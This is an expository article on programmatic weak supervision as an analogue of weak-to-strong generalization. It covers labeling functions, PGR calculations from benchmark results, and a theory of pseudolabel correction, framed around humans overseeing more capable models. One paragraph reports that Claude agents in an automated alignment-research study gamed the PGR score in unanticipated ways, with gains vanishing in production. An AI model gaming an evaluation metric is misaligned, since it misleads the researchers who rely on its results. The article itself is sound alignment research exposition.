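# Programmatic weak supervision as an experimental analogue of weak-to-strong generalization

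## Training on labels from rules and on labels from weaker models

Programmatic weak supervision trains a model without anyone labeling each example by hand. Someone who knows the task writes short programs that guess labels, runs them over a large amount of unlabeled data, and trains a model on the guesses. The model is often more accurate than the programs. Similarly, in weak-to-strong generalization, a capable model learns from a less capable model's labels and then outperforms it. AI safety researchers study this because they expect people to be in the less capable model's position, judging the work of systems that are better at the task than they are.

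Programmatic weak supervision started as a way to spend less money on correct labels, while weak-to-strong research started from safety researchers' fear that for some tasks nobody will be able to supply correct labels at any price. The training problem is much the same in both cases. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) describes its subject as a special type of learning from unreliable labels, and cites work on labeling rules as an example of the wider field. *DC-W2S* (2026), which trains models to check reasoning in biology, also treats weak-to-strong generalization and methods for combining noisy votes as two approaches to imperfect supervision. If the problems are similar enough, researchers could use experiments with rules, which are cheap and easy to inspect, to learn about the case that worries safety researchers.

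### Rules that label film reviews

Take the task of deciding whether a film review is favorable. A labeling function is a short program that reads one review and either gives it a label or abstains. One could look like this:

```
def mentions_boredom(review):
    if "boring" in review.lower():
        return NEGATIVE
    return ABSTAIN
```

This keyword rule is crude. It gets "never boring" wrong and abstains on most reviews. Such flaws are normal for the method, and *Reliable Programmatic Weak Supervision with Confidence Intervals for Label Probabilities* (2025) describes labeling functions as inexpensive and often highly unreliable. Labels can also come from sources other than keyword rules. In *A Survey on Programmatic Weak Supervision*, Zhang, Hsieh and colleagues (2022) include knowledge-base lookups, individual crowd workers, models built for a related task, and ready-made tools such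 as TextBlob, which can assign a sentiment label to a review. A language model can also write the functions, as in *ScriptoriumWS* (2025), which prompts a code-writing model to do so.

With two more keyword rules, four invented reviews are enough to show what can happen:

| Review | "boring" | "wonderful" | "waste of" | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wonderful from start to finish. | abstains | positive | abstains | positive |
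| Wonderful scenery, boring script, a waste of an evening. | negative | positive | negative | negative |
| Three hours long and never boring. | negative | abstains | abstains | negative (wrong) |
| I checked my watch before the first murder. | abstains | abstains | abstains | no label |

The label model turns each row of votes into one label. The simplest kind takes a majority vote, while others estimate how accurate each function is and weight its votes accordingly. The output is a pseudolabel, a training label that may be wrong and is sometimes expressed as a probability. Coverage is the share of reviews that get at least one vote, here three out of four.

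The last step is to train an end model on the pseudolabels. The end model is an ordinary classifier that takes the text of a review as input. It does not need the votes after training, so it can classify the watch review, on which every rule abstained.

*WRENCH* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark of 22 datasets for weak supervision, provides real figures for this task. Its film-review data has 20,000 training reviews and five labeling functions, four based on keywords and one on longer expressions. On average, a function labels 23.6 percent of the reviews and is right about 70 percent of the time. Together, the five functions cover 87.6 percent of the reviews, leaving roughly one in eight without a vote.

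Several label models in the benchmark score between 70 and 71 percent when applied directly to test reviews, so combining the votes adds hardly any accuracy over the average single rule. But when Zhang and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a language model pretrained on a large body of text, on the output of those label models, it scored about 85 to 87 percent. With true labels, the same model reached 93.25 percent. The researchers chose the training settings using 2,500 correctly labeled reviews, so the pipeline still relied on some clean labels.

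The choice of end model matters a good deal. When trained on the same majority-vote pseudolabels, a small neural network working from precomputed text features scored 77.1 percent, while the language models BERT and RoBERTa scored 79.7 and 85.8 percent.

### Why an end model can beat its rules

The idea goes back to *Data Programming* (Ratner, De Sa and colleagues, 2016), which proposed that users write labeling functions and that a statistical model resolve the conflicts between them. Its example is a search for sentences that describe a gene causing a disease. One function looks up the gene and disease in a knowledge base and labels a few cases fairly accurately, another applies a loose heuristic to many more, and a third combines the two approaches. A year later, *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) turned the method into a complete system and tested it on six tasks, including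 work with the US Department of Veterans Affairs and the Food and Drug Administration.

They attribute the end model's advantage to its access to features that occur alongside the ones the rules use. In the film example, reviews with the word "boring" also tend to contain "predictable" or complaints about the running time. The end model learns those associations and can use them when "boring" is absent.

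A little arithmetic shows how far this can go. Suppose 90 percent of the reviews containing "predictable" are unfavorable, and suppose the pseudolabels are wrong 30 percent of the time, at random. Then the share of these reviews with a negative pseudolabel is

0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66.

A model that predicts the more common label will call all of these reviews negative. It will be right 90 percent of the time, after learning from labels that are right 70 percent of the time.

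This argument depends on the assumption that labeling errors are random. Keyword rules make systematic errors. For example, a rule that labels "boring" as negative gets "never boring" wrong every time. A flexible end model can easily fit its training data by learning that "boring" means negative, which reproduces the rule along with its mistakes. The end model could use the other words in the text to improve on the rules, but nothing in the setup forces it to.

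In the 2016 paper, Ratner and colleagues proved that with a fixed set of labeling functions, the end model's error falls as unlabeled data grows, at the same rate as ordinary training improves with more labeled data. One condition of this guarantee is that once the votes on an example are known, the example's features carry no further information about its true class. For film reviews, this would mean that the text of "I checked my watch before the first murder" gives no clue to the verdict beyond the fact that three rules abstained. If the condition held, no end model could beat the best possible combination of the votes. The guarantee therefore explains why the method can match training on true labels, but not how an end model can outperform the combined votes, which is the effect of interest here. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) offers an account of that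 effect that covers both rules and weaker models.

There is plenty of evidence that the effect is real. One of the Snorkel tasks is to find statements in medical abstracts that a chemical causes a disease. All 33 labeling functions abstain on the sentence "Myasthenia gravis presenting as weakness after magnesium administration", but the neural network trained on their output correctly classified it as a causal claim.

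The overall results for that task are more mixed than the anecdote. Ratner and colleagues report precision (the share of flagged cases that are correct), recall (the share of true cases that get flagged) and F1, an average of the two that is closer to the lower one. The end model had a higher F1 than the combined rules, 45.3 compared with 38.5. It found many cases that the rules had missed, which raised recall from 30.4 to 54.3, but it also produced more false alarms, and precision fell from 52.3 to 38.8. In a search for chemical reactions, precision and recall both improved, and F1 rose from 33.8 to 54.1.

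In a task with X-ray images, the rules and the end model were about as separate as they can be. The labeling functions used radiologists' written reports and the end model used only the images, so it could not have copied a keyword rule directly. It scored 72.0 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, while the same kind of network trained on hand-made labels scored 76.2.

The end model is sometimes worse than the combined rules. In a search of news articles for married couples, the combined rules had an F1 of 57.4 and the end model had 54.2.

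### A small model labels, a large model learns

Burns and colleagues, a team at OpenAI, replaced the rules with a model. Their procedure for any given task has three steps.

1. Fine-tune a small pretrained language model on true labels, and have it label a fresh set of examples. Fine-tuning means further training of a model that has already learned from a large amount of general text. The small model is the weak supervisor.
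2. Fine-tune a much larger pretrained model on those labels. This is the strong student.
3. Fine-tune the same large model on true labels. Its accuracy is the strong ceiling, an estimate of what the student could do with good supervision.

The student's accuracy will typically fall somewhere between the other two. Performance gap recovered, or PGR, measures where:

PGR = (student accuracy − supervisor accuracy) / (strong ceiling − supervisor accuracy)

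A student that is no better than its supervisor has a PGR of 0, and one that reaches the ceiling has a PGR of 1. The formula also works when the labels come from rules. In the film-review benchmark, a label model named MeTaL scores 70.96 percent, RoBERTa trained on its labels scores 87.23 percent, and RoBERTa trained on true labels scores 93.25 percent. The student recovers 16.27 of the 22.29 points between MeTaL and the ceiling, which is a PGR of 0.73.

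PGR is a meaningful measure of recovery only when the strong ceiling lies above the supervisor. In the search for married couples, the network had an F1 score of 54.2 with both the rules' labels and hand-made labels, while the combined rules scored 57.4. The PGR is therefore exactly 1, although the student is worse than its supervisor. PGR also doesn't show the absolute size of the gain, because recovering half of a two-point gap gives the same value as recovering half of a thirty-point gap.

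*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) calls a PGR above zero counterintuitive, since training explicitly pushes the strong model to fit the weak model's labels. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, a strong model that fit those labels perfectly would imitate the weak model exactly and have a PGR of 0. They hoped for better because a large pretrained model probably already has a good internal representation of the task, which the weak labels only have to bring out. Later work supports this. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) examined hundreds of language-model checkpoints (saved versions of models) and found that weak-to-strong generalization appears only once pretraining has gone far enough.

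OpenAI ran the experiment with models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute differed by up to seven orders of magnitude. There were three kinds of task:

- **Language tasks.** These were 22 public datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, all converted to a choice between two answers. When a model at roughly the level of GPT-2, a 2019 system, labeled the data for GPT-4, the student typically recovered about half the gap. Results were weaker at the far end of the range: with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median PGR was about 0.25.
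- **Chess puzzles.** The student had to find the best move. PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and could pass 0.4 when supervisor and student were close in size.
- **Reward modeling.** A reward model predicts which of two chatbot answers people will prefer, and developers then train the chatbot to score well on it. Here students usually recovered only about 10 percent of the gap, and almost never more than 20.

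The low figure for reward modeling is the most troubling of these, because that task is closest to how companies steer their models.

Burns and colleagues found that simple changes to the training helped in some settings, but none they tried worked in every setting. On language tasks, the most effective change was an extra term in the training objective that reinforces the student's confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradict the labels. It raised the median PGR for the smallest supervisor and largest student from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. Where supervisor and student were similar in size, it had little effect or did some harm.

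These results are from 2023, and some later numbers are much higher. In a study that the newsletter Import AI (2026) covered in April, Anthropic had its model Claude work on the problem. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that two human researchers spent seven days refining earlier methods on a pair of small open models and reached a PGR of 0.23. Claude agents then raised it to 0.97 in five more days. Anthropic also reports that the agents gamed the score in ways the researchers had not anticipated, and according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the gains vanished in production. A PGR of 0.97 on one pair of small models is therefore poor evidence that the general problem is close to solved.

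*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), a newer study of reward modeling, tests reward models on kinds of preferences absent from their training data. On these preferences, a student trained plainly on weak labels scored 1.15 points below one trained on true labels from the same source, and a method named ANCHOR cut that difference to 0.23 points. Both figures are distances from the score reached with true labels, while OpenAI's 10 percent is the share of a performance gap that was recovered, so they cannot be compared directly. ANCHOR's students still trailed models trained directly on the new preferences, but much of that difference also appeared when students were trained on true labels.

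### People supervising stronger models

The experiment was motivated by a concern about reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method developers use to shape the behavior of AI systems. People rate a model's outputs, and training makes highly rated behavior more likely. This works as long as the raters can tell good output from bad. Burns and colleagues ask the reader to imagine an assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. The people in charge could not reliably judge whether the code does what they asked, whether it is safe to run, or whether the assistant is answering questions about it honestly, so their ratings would contain errors. It is unclear whether a model trained on such ratings would learn to do what the raters intended or to produce whatever they would approve of, mistakes included.

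This was mostly a future problem when OpenAI published the paper. *Trust Functions* (2026) treats it as partly a current one, on the grounds that language models already surpass people on some complex tasks.

There are three pairs of supervisor and student to distinguish: rules and an end model, a small model and a large model, and humans and a superhuman model. Researchers can repeat the experiment with either of the first two pairs as often as they like, because they have true labels for scoring the student and measuring the strong ceiling. With humans and a superhuman model, the tasks that matter most would have no true labels, so researchers could not compute a PGR and have to draw evidence about that pair by analogy.

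Burns and colleagues name two weaknesses in their own analogy. First, superhuman models will probably represent human behavior in detail, which would make human errors easy to imitate, whereas a large model today may not already represent a smaller model's errors. Second, today's models were trained on a lot of text by people who can do the tasks, so the ability may be unusually easy to bring out. No such text would exist for abilities beyond the human level.

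Labeling with rules does not solve the second problem, because RoBERTa had also learned from human writing before it was trained on pseudolabels. On the first problem, rules may be a closer analogue than a small supervisor model to humans supervising superhuman models. A language model can very easily represent whether a review contains the word "boring", and a student that can represent its supervisor's rule that easily can also copy it.

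## How the parts of the two settings correspond

Labeling rules and a small language model both supply labels for a more capable model to learn from. Most of the other parts of the two settings also correspond.

| Part | Programmatic weak supervision | Weak-to-strong experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | One labeling function, or a label model that combines several | A small pretrained language model |
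| Source of its knowledge | The person who wrote the rules | Pretraining, then true labels for the task |
| Pseudolabels | A class or a probability, with gaps where every rule abstains | A class or a probability for every example |
| Strong student | The end model, often a pretrained language model | A larger pretrained language model |
| Strong ceiling | The end model after training on true labels | The large model after training on true labels |
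| Usual measure of success | Accuracy or F1, sometimes the gain over the weak labels | Performance gap recovered (PGR) |

The pseudolabels in the two settings are very similar. In Burns and colleagues' language tasks, the small model produced probabilities rather than single classes. Label models can also produce probabilities, and Zhang and colleagues found that end models usually learn more from these than from single classes, especially if they are deep networks. They think probabilities make a deep network less likely to fit the errors in the labels.

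The ceilings, which come from training on true labels, also correspond. Burns and colleagues describe theirs as, intuitively, everything the strong model knows about the task, but a student trained on worse labels can exceed it. One of the benchmark's datasets, for detecting spam in YouTube comments, has just 1,586 training examples. BERT scored 97.52 percent on it with true labels and 98.00 percent with majority-vote labels. COSINE, a training method in which the model also learns from its own confident predictions, helped with the second score. The benchmark's version of the search for married couples has no ceiling because it has no true training labels.

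### Three ways to relate the settings

Burns and colleagues treat weak-to-strong learning as a special type of weakly supervised learning, so on their view rules and small models are two kinds of unreliable supervisor. People could also be supervisors, and the paper suggests that future work could collect labels from third-graders. The weak-to-strong case differs in how far the student's ability exceeds the supervisor's, and in the errors that result. A small model's errors depend on the example, because some examples are harder for it, whereas much research on noisy labels assumes that errors fall evenly across examples. Burns and colleagues compare learning from a small model's labels to learning from biased data when nobody knows what the bias is. Someone can usually identify a keyword rule's bias by reading the rule.

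*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* treats training a strong pretrained model on very coarse rules as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization. The paper defines a teacher as any function that takes an example and returns either a label or an abstention. A keyword rule fits this definition, and so does a label model, or a language model whose low-confidence answers researchers discard. Such a teacher always gives the same example the same output, so its mistakes depend on the example and are not random. People fit the definition less well, since a tired rater may judge the same answer differently on another day.

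Both classifications can be right, because they use the terms differently. In the OpenAI paper, the broad category is a kind of training data. The theoretical paper uses "weak-to-strong generalization" for an outcome in which the student corrects some of its teacher's mistakes and also does well on examples the teacher left unlabeled. Training on rules is one way to get that outcome. The choice of classification affects whether findings about one setting apply to the other. If rules are a special case, a theorem about all teachers applies to them directly, and an experiment with rules tests the theorem. If rules and small models are separate parts of a larger category, applying a finding about one to the other requires a separate argument that the difference between them doesn't matter.

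Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024) draw the most specific correspondence between the two settings in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*. They treat the label model as the weak model and run the same kind of experiment in both settings. In the rule-based setting, Snorkel's label model supervises a four-layer neural network on nine datasets from the WRENCH benchmark. In the language-model setting, Qwen1.5 with 0.5 billion parameters supervises Llama 3 with 8 billion on 19 datasets.

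This match makes the combined vote the score to beat, which is a harder test than beating one rule. The film reviews show how much harder. The average rule labels 23.6 percent of the reviews, about 70 percent of them correctly. If it guessed at random on the rest, its accuracy over all reviews would be

0.236 × 0.70 + 0.764 × 0.50 ≈ 0.55.

The MeTaL label model, which combines all five rules, scores 70.96 percent. Most of its improvement over a single rule comes from coverage, since combining the rules leaves few labels to be guessed. RoBERTa, trained on MeTaL's labels, has a PGR of 0.84 if the baseline is the average single rule and 0.73 if the baseline is MeTaL. The lower figure is fairer because RoBERTa learned from the combined labels, and comparing it with a single rule would count the label model's improvement as RoBERTa's.

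Under the broad definition, either baseline can be the teacher if it produced the training labels. The film-review experiment in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* uses a single rule to produce them, so it doesn't need to combine labels from several rules. The rule counts the words "incredible" and "horrible" and labels each review according to which occurs more often.

In *Weaker Than You Think*, a critical study of weak supervision, Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) also treat the label sources as a model. They call these sources the most basic classification model, run them on the test examples and score the output like any other predictions. Scoring the rules this way makes it possible to calculate a PGR, because the formula requires the supervisor's test score.

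Most of the elaborate label models, which combine the votes in more complex ways, do not significantly outperform a majority vote once the end model is trained. In Zhang and colleagues' results, RoBERTa averages 73.6 across ten text datasets when trained on majority-vote probabilities, and 71.1 when trained on MeTaL's. A plain majority vote is therefore a reasonable stand-in for the weak supervisor, and it is much easier to understand.

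### What makes a supervisor weak

In the OpenAI experiments, the weak supervisor is in effect a smaller version of the strong student. The models share a general architecture and a pretraining dataset, and differ in how much computation went into pretraining them. A keyword rule has no pretraining and no obvious measure of capacity, so it can't be placed on the same scale as the student.

The knowledge in a rule also comes from a different source, the person who wrote it. Zhu and colleagues list some of the rules for the film reviews, including one that labels a review negative if it contains "than this", "than the film" or "than the movie", and another that labels it positive if a word such as "highly" or "definitely" comes before "recommend". Whoever wrote the first rule presumably knew that people who dislike a film often say they have seen better.

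The person who wrote the rule could almost certainly read a review and say whether it was favorable, but the rule is weak because its few words express only a little of what that person knows. A small model is weak because it cannot do the task well, as would be true of a person asked to judge a million lines of complicated code. In this respect small models are the closer analogue to people supervising superhuman models, although rules may be closer in how easily a student model can imitate them. Small models are also an imperfect analogue, since they learned the task from true labels, which those people may not have.

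Shin and colleagues offer a definition of weakness that doesn't depend on size or on the source of the supervisor's knowledge. They divide an example into easy features, which the supervisor can use, and hard features, which it cannot. Removing the hard features leaves a weak supervisor's prediction unchanged:

f_weak(easy, hard) = f_weak(easy, 0).

The "boring" rule satisfies this equation exactly, because it returns the same label even if all the other words in the review are deleted. A small language model satisfies it only approximately, because it receives the whole text and probably extracts some information from most of it. The definition is still useful because it identifies what a student has to add in either setting, which is the ability to use patterns that did not affect the labels.

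### What makes a student strong

A student could have this ability because it sees more of the input than its supervisor, has more capacity, or has had more pretraining. The usual experiments change more than one of these at once. An end model such as RoBERTa has all three advantages over a keyword rule, and OpenAI's larger models have both more capacity and more pretraining than the small ones. A few results help to separate the causes.

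A student can see more of the input than its teacher and still learn only the teacher's rule. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* considers a student that receives the count of every word in a review, while its teacher looks only for "incredible" and "horrible". The student is a linear classifier, so it gives each word a weight and adds up the weights of the words in the review. It can fit the teacher's labels perfectly by giving "incredible" a large positive weight, "horrible" a large negative one and every other word zero. It can then only guess on reviews that contain neither word. Limiting the size of the weights during training might prevent the student from copying the rule in this way.

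The outcome changes when the same type of classifier takes SentenceBERT embeddings as input. These are lists of numbers that a pretrained model computes to represent the meaning of a text. This student improves on the rule on texts the rule labels and does reasonably well on texts it doesn't. The improvement comes from the embeddings, since the classifier is as simple as before.

Zhu and colleagues tested the effect of pretraining more directly. They trained three versions of RoBERTa on weak labels. The original was pretrained on about 100 billion words, and the other two on 10 million and 1 million. The 10-million-word version has the same architecture as the original, so differences in capacity can't explain a difference between their results. More pretraining helped. When the pretraining corpus was small, the model learned the weak labels faster than the true ones and struggled to beat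 the weak labels' accuracy at any point in training. When the corpus was large, the model's early predictions agreed with the true labels more often than with the weak labels, even though it was trained only on the weak ones. With long enough training, its predictions moved toward the weak labels.

This supports the comparison between the settings. If strength came mostly from seeing more of the input, we could learn little from rule experiments about small and large language models, which read the same text. Pretraining matters in both settings, so it is less clear that the comparison extends to a student that has not been pretrained, such as a small network trained from scratch on the output of a label model.

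### PGR and relative gain

Researchers who work with rules often have a more practical question than OpenAI did. They already have the rules, and they want to know whether an end model is worth training. Zhu and colleagues therefore measure the relative gain over the weak labels:

relative gain = (student score − weak-label score) / weak-label score

They count a method as useful only if this number is above zero.

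Suppose the combined rules are right 70 percent of the time, the end model trained on their labels scores 80 percent, and the same model scores 90 percent with true labels. Then

PGR = (80 − 70) / (90 − 70) = 0.5

relative gain = (80 − 70) / 70 ≈ 0.14, or 14 percent.

The same ten-point gain is half of the possible improvement when measured by PGR and a 14 percent improvement when measured by relative gain. If the ceiling were 82 percent instead of 90, PGR would rise to 0.83 and relative gain would stay the same. PGR is better for the safety question of how much of the student's ability the weak labels bring out. Relative gain doesn't require a ceiling, so researchers can calculate it when they have true labels for a test set but not for training.

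A very poor supervisor can make the relative gain very large. On the benchmark's text-message spam dataset, the label model MeTaL has an F1 score of 7.06, and RoBERTa trained on its labels scores 93.00. The relative gain is more than 1,200 percent, mainly because MeTaL's score is so low. With a ceiling of 96.31, the PGR is 0.96.

### PGR for students trained on rules

Zhang and colleagues did not report PGR, but they published the three scores needed to calculate it. The table below uses their 2021 accuracies, in percent, with MeTaL as the supervisor and RoBERTa as the student. The last two columns are new calculations from those scores.

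| Dataset | Label model | Student | Ceiling | PGR | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (film reviews) | 70.96 | 87.23 | 93.25 | 0.73 | 23% |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 68.30 | 92.22 | 97.13 | 0.83 | 35% |
| AGNews (news topics) | 62.27 | 86.87 | 91.39 | 0.84 | 40% |
| TREC (question types) | 57.60 | 65.60 | 96.68 | 0.20 | 14% |

The TREC task is to classify questions by the type of answer they call for, such as a person, a place or a number. The relative gain is 14 percent, as in the invented example, but the PGR is 0.20 instead of 0.5. The PGR is lower because RoBERTa could do much better with true labels, a difference the relative gain doesn't reflect.

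The labels only partly explain the low figure. When Zhang and colleagues trained RoBERTa on MeTaL's labels with COSINE, its accuracy on TREC rose to 79.84 percent, a PGR of 0.57. OpenAI's confidence term had a similar effect on language tasks when the gap between the models was widest. The two methods differ in detail, but both reinforce the student's own confident predictions, and both substantially improved the results with the same supervisor.

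On the other three datasets, PGR is well above the roughly 0.5 typical of GPT-4 on OpenAI's language tasks. This doesn't show that rules are better supervisors, because the students and tasks are different, and Zhang and colleagues used clean labels to choose their training settings. The label models' scores may also be unusually low because they include guesses on examples where every rule abstains, which make up about 31 percent of AGNews.

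PGR also depends on which student the researchers choose, because each student has its own ceiling. The film reviews again make a convenient test, with MeTaL supplying the labels each time:

| Student | Accuracy with MeTaL's labels | Accuracy with true labels | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small neural network | 77.61 | 81.79 | 0.61 |
| BERT | 81.23 | 91.58 | 0.50 |
| RoBERTa | 87.23 | 93.25 | 0.73 |

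BERT is more accurate than the small network but has a lower PGR. It gained more from the weak labels, but that gain was a smaller share of its much larger possible gain. Someone who wants an accurate classifier should still prefer BERT here.

Some of the benchmark's other datasets give much worse results. The task in ChemProt is to identify how a chemical and a protein in a research abstract are related. MeTaL scored 51.96 percent, RoBERTa trained on its labels scored 42.02 and the ceiling was 86.98, for a PGR of −0.28. This PGR is weak evidence because the student's accuracy had a standard deviation of 11.91 points across five runs, which is larger than the gap between student and supervisor. RoBERTa was far more stable when trained on majority-vote probabilities, and scored 57.31 percent.

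In CDR, the search for chemicals that cause diseases, the ceiling is again below the supervisor. MeTaL has an F1 of 69.61, while RoBERTa reaches 65.86 with true labels and 59.19 with MeTaL's. The PGR is 2.78, which looks like a very strong result even though the student scored ten points below its supervisor. The relative gain is −15 percent, which is correctly negative.

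## Expansion: a theory that covers both settings

Training pushes a student to match its labels, including the wrong ones. When an end model outperforms the rules that labeled its data, or a large model outperforms the small model that taught it, the student has failed to match some of those wrong labels. A theory of both settings has to explain why. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, by Hunter Lang, David Sontag and Aravindan Vijayaraghavan, does so with two theorems. One is about pseudolabel correction, in which the student is more accurate than its labels on the examples that had them, and the other is about coverage expansion, in which the student does well on examples the teacher left unlabeled.

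The idea behind the theorems is that a mislabeled example often closely resembles correctly labeled ones. A student that treats similar examples alike cannot fit the wrong label without also getting some of the correctly labeled examples wrong.

### Why earlier bounds allow no gain

An error bound is a guarantee that a student's error will not exceed some figure. It can explain a gain over the labels only if that figure can be lower than the error of the labels. Lang and colleagues checked whether this was true of a bound from *Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020), which proposes a faster label model. They applied it to a simple case with one rule and two equally common classes, where the rule has the same coverage and the same error rate, a, in each class. The bound then simplifies to

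student error ≤ P(covered) × 4a(1 − a) + P(uncovered).

If the rule labels 40 percent of the examples and gets 20 percent of those labels wrong, the result is

0.4 × 0.64 + 0.6 = 0.856.

Flipping a coin would give an error of 0.5.

The figure is high because the bound measures how far the label model's probabilities are from the truth. When the rule correctly labels a negative review, the true probability of negative is 1, but a label model with the correct error rate for the rule assigns 0.8 to negative and 0.2 to positive. It is off by 0.2 on each class, or 0.4 in total. On a mislabeled review it is off by 1.6 in total. The average over the covered reviews is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 1.6 = 0.64, more than three times the rule's error rate of 0.2. On uncovered reviews the label model can only assign 0.5 to each class, which is off by 1 in total, so every uncovered review counts as an error.

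This calculation does not depend on the student. The full bound also adds the student's disagreement with the labels, but that only makes the result larger. The bound therefore cannot distinguish a student that copies the rule from one that corrects it.

Other approaches fail for different reasons. The 2016 guarantee by Ratner and colleagues assumes that the text adds nothing once the votes are known, which rules out any gain. Much of the theory of noisy labels assumes random errors, for example that every negative review has the same chance of receiving a positive label. But a rule's errors are not random, so they do not average out.

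The uncovered examples create another difficulty. When training data differs from the data a model will be used on, statisticians often give more weight to the training examples most typical of the new data. This requires some overlap between the two, but here there is none, because the rule labels every example in the training set and none in the uncovered set.

### One rule and two students

A theory also has to explain why the same labels help one student and not another. Lang and colleagues trained two linear classifiers on labels from the rule based on "incredible" and "horrible", which labels only about 6 percent of the film reviews. One classifier used word counts as input and the other used SentenceBERT embeddings. The table shows the percentage of test reviews each classified correctly.

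| Reviews | Rule | Word counts | SentenceBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered, negative | 89.5 | 89.5 | 95.5 |
| Covered, positive | 67.1 | 67.1 | 69.1 |
| Uncovered, negative | no label | 100.0 | 85.8 |
| Uncovered, positive | no label | 0.0 | 74.9 |
| All reviews | – | 50.1 | 81.8 |
| All reviews, after training on true labels | – | 84.9 | 89.4 |

The student with word counts matched the rule's accuracy exactly on covered reviews and called every other review negative. The same kind of classifier reached 84.9 percent accuracy with true labels, so the student had the capacity to do better. It copied the rule, which the weak labels allowed.

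The student with embeddings came within eight points of its ceiling, even though the rule had labeled little of the data. It corrected more than half of the rule's errors on covered negative reviews, but on covered positive reviews it gained two points on average, well within the variation between training runs (a standard deviation of 4.6 points). Because the gain can differ this much between classes, the theorems treat each class separately.

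### Neighbors, robustness and expansion

To apply the theory, we first choose which examples count as similar, or "neighbors". The neighborhood of an example x, written N(x), is the set of its neighbors. Any definition of neighbor is allowed as long as it is symmetric, meaning that if x is a neighbor of y, then y is a neighbor of x. For example, neighbors could be paraphrases, or texts whose embeddings lie within some distance of each other.

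An example from Lang and colleagues shows why they use paraphrases in their experiment. A negative review contains the sentence "Watching it was an incredible burden." The rule labels it positive because of the word "incredible". If that word is replaced with "horrible", the rule labels the review correctly, and if it is left out, the rule abstains. The three versions mean nearly the same thing, so they are neighbors, but the first is mislabeled, the second is correctly labeled and the third is uncovered.

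A student is robust at x if it gives x and all of its neighbors the same label. A student that calls the "incredible burden" review positive and the "horrible burden" review negative is not robust at either review.

Expansion describes how two sets of examples are connected. Call the sets A and B, and let U be some part of B. N(U) is then the set of all neighbors of the examples in U. The sets satisfy (c, q)-expansion if every U that makes up more than a share q of B satisfies

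P(N(U) | A) > c × P(U | B).

Here P(U | B) is the share of B that lies in U, and P(N(U) | A) is the share of A that has a neighbor in U. The condition means that any part of B that isn't too small has neighbors in a reasonably large part of A. c sets how large that part of A must be, and the condition doesn't apply to parts whose share of B is below q.

Suppose a rule covers 1,000 negative reviews and labels 800 of them correctly. Let B be those 800 and A the 200 mislabeled ones. With c = 0.9, any set of 600 reviews in B (75 percent of B) must together have more than 135 neighbors in A (67.5 percent of A). With c = 0.3, more than 45 would be enough.

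The theorems require expansion only from sets U that some possible student could produce, such as the correctly labeled reviews on which that student is both robust and right. Requiring every U to expand would be too strong, since U could be the set of reviews in B that have no neighbors in A. Restricting the sets this way makes the value of c depend on the type of student as well as on the data.

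Larger neighborhoods make expansion easier to achieve because they connect more examples, but they also make it harder for a student to be robust. If neighborhoods are so large that they connect favorable reviews to unfavorable ones, a robust student has to misclassify some of them.

### How a student corrects wrong labels

In the example of the 1,000 covered negative reviews, with c = 0.9, more than 90 percent of the 200 mislabeled reviews have a neighbor among the 800 correctly labeled ones. If a student is robust everywhere and gets all 800 right, it gives each mislabeled review with such a neighbor the same label as that neighbor. That label is negative, which is correct because all 1,000 reviews are negative. The student therefore corrects more than 180 wrong labels without any information about which labels were wrong.

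Every correction is also a disagreement with the training labels, so this student disagrees with more than 18 percent of them. Being less accurate would not lower that figure. If the student were right on only 700 of the 800 correctly labeled reviews, expansion would guarantee fewer corrections (more than 157), but its 100 mistakes would also be disagreements, bringing the total above 257. In general, a fully robust student has to disagree with more than a share c × a of its labels, so it cannot fit them perfectly.

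Theorem 4.1 turns this argument into a bound on the student's true error. For the covered examples of one class, let

- a be the share with a wrong label,
- d be the share on which the student disagrees with the label, and
- n be the share on which the student is not robust.

Then

true error ≤ d + a(1 − 1.5c) + n × 2a/(1 − 2a).

The theorem has three conditions. The error rate a must be below one half. The sets of correctly labeled examples on which a possible student is robust and correct must satisfy (c, q)-expansion toward the mislabeled examples, with q below 0.75(1 − 2a). The share of examples on which the student disagrees with the label or is not robust must be at most (1 − a + 3ca)/4.

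With a = 0.2, the cutoff q can be anything below 0.45, so only fairly large sets have to expand. The limit in the last condition is 0.335 when c = 0.9 and 0.245 when c = 0.3.

Without any expansion, the best available guarantee is that the true error is at most d + a, because the student can be wrong only where it disagrees with the label or where the label is wrong. For a student that disagrees with 20 percent of its labels, that gives 0.4. If the student is fully robust, so that n = 0, Theorem 4.1 gives

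0.2 + 0.2 × (1 − 1.35) = 0.13 when c = 0.9, and

0.2 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.45) = 0.31 when c = 0.3.

The labels have an error of 0.2, so strong expansion guarantees that this student is more accurate than its labels, but under weak expansion it could be less accurate.

It is easy to put impossible values into this formula. With 15 percent disagreement, the formula gives a bound of 0.26 when c = 0.3 and 0.08 when c = 0.9. But 15 percent disagreement is impossible for a fully robust student at c = 0.9, because it must disagree with more than 18 percent of the labels.

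Theorem 4.1 is a simplified form of a tighter bound that Lang and colleagues prove in an appendix:

true error ≤ [d − a(2k − 1) + 2kan] / (1 − 2ka), where k = c/(1 − a + ca).

The table compares the two for a fully robust student with a = 0.2.

| c | Disagreement must exceed | Actual disagreement, d | Theorem 4.1 | Tighter bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.15 (impossible) | 0.08 | −0.03 |
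| 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
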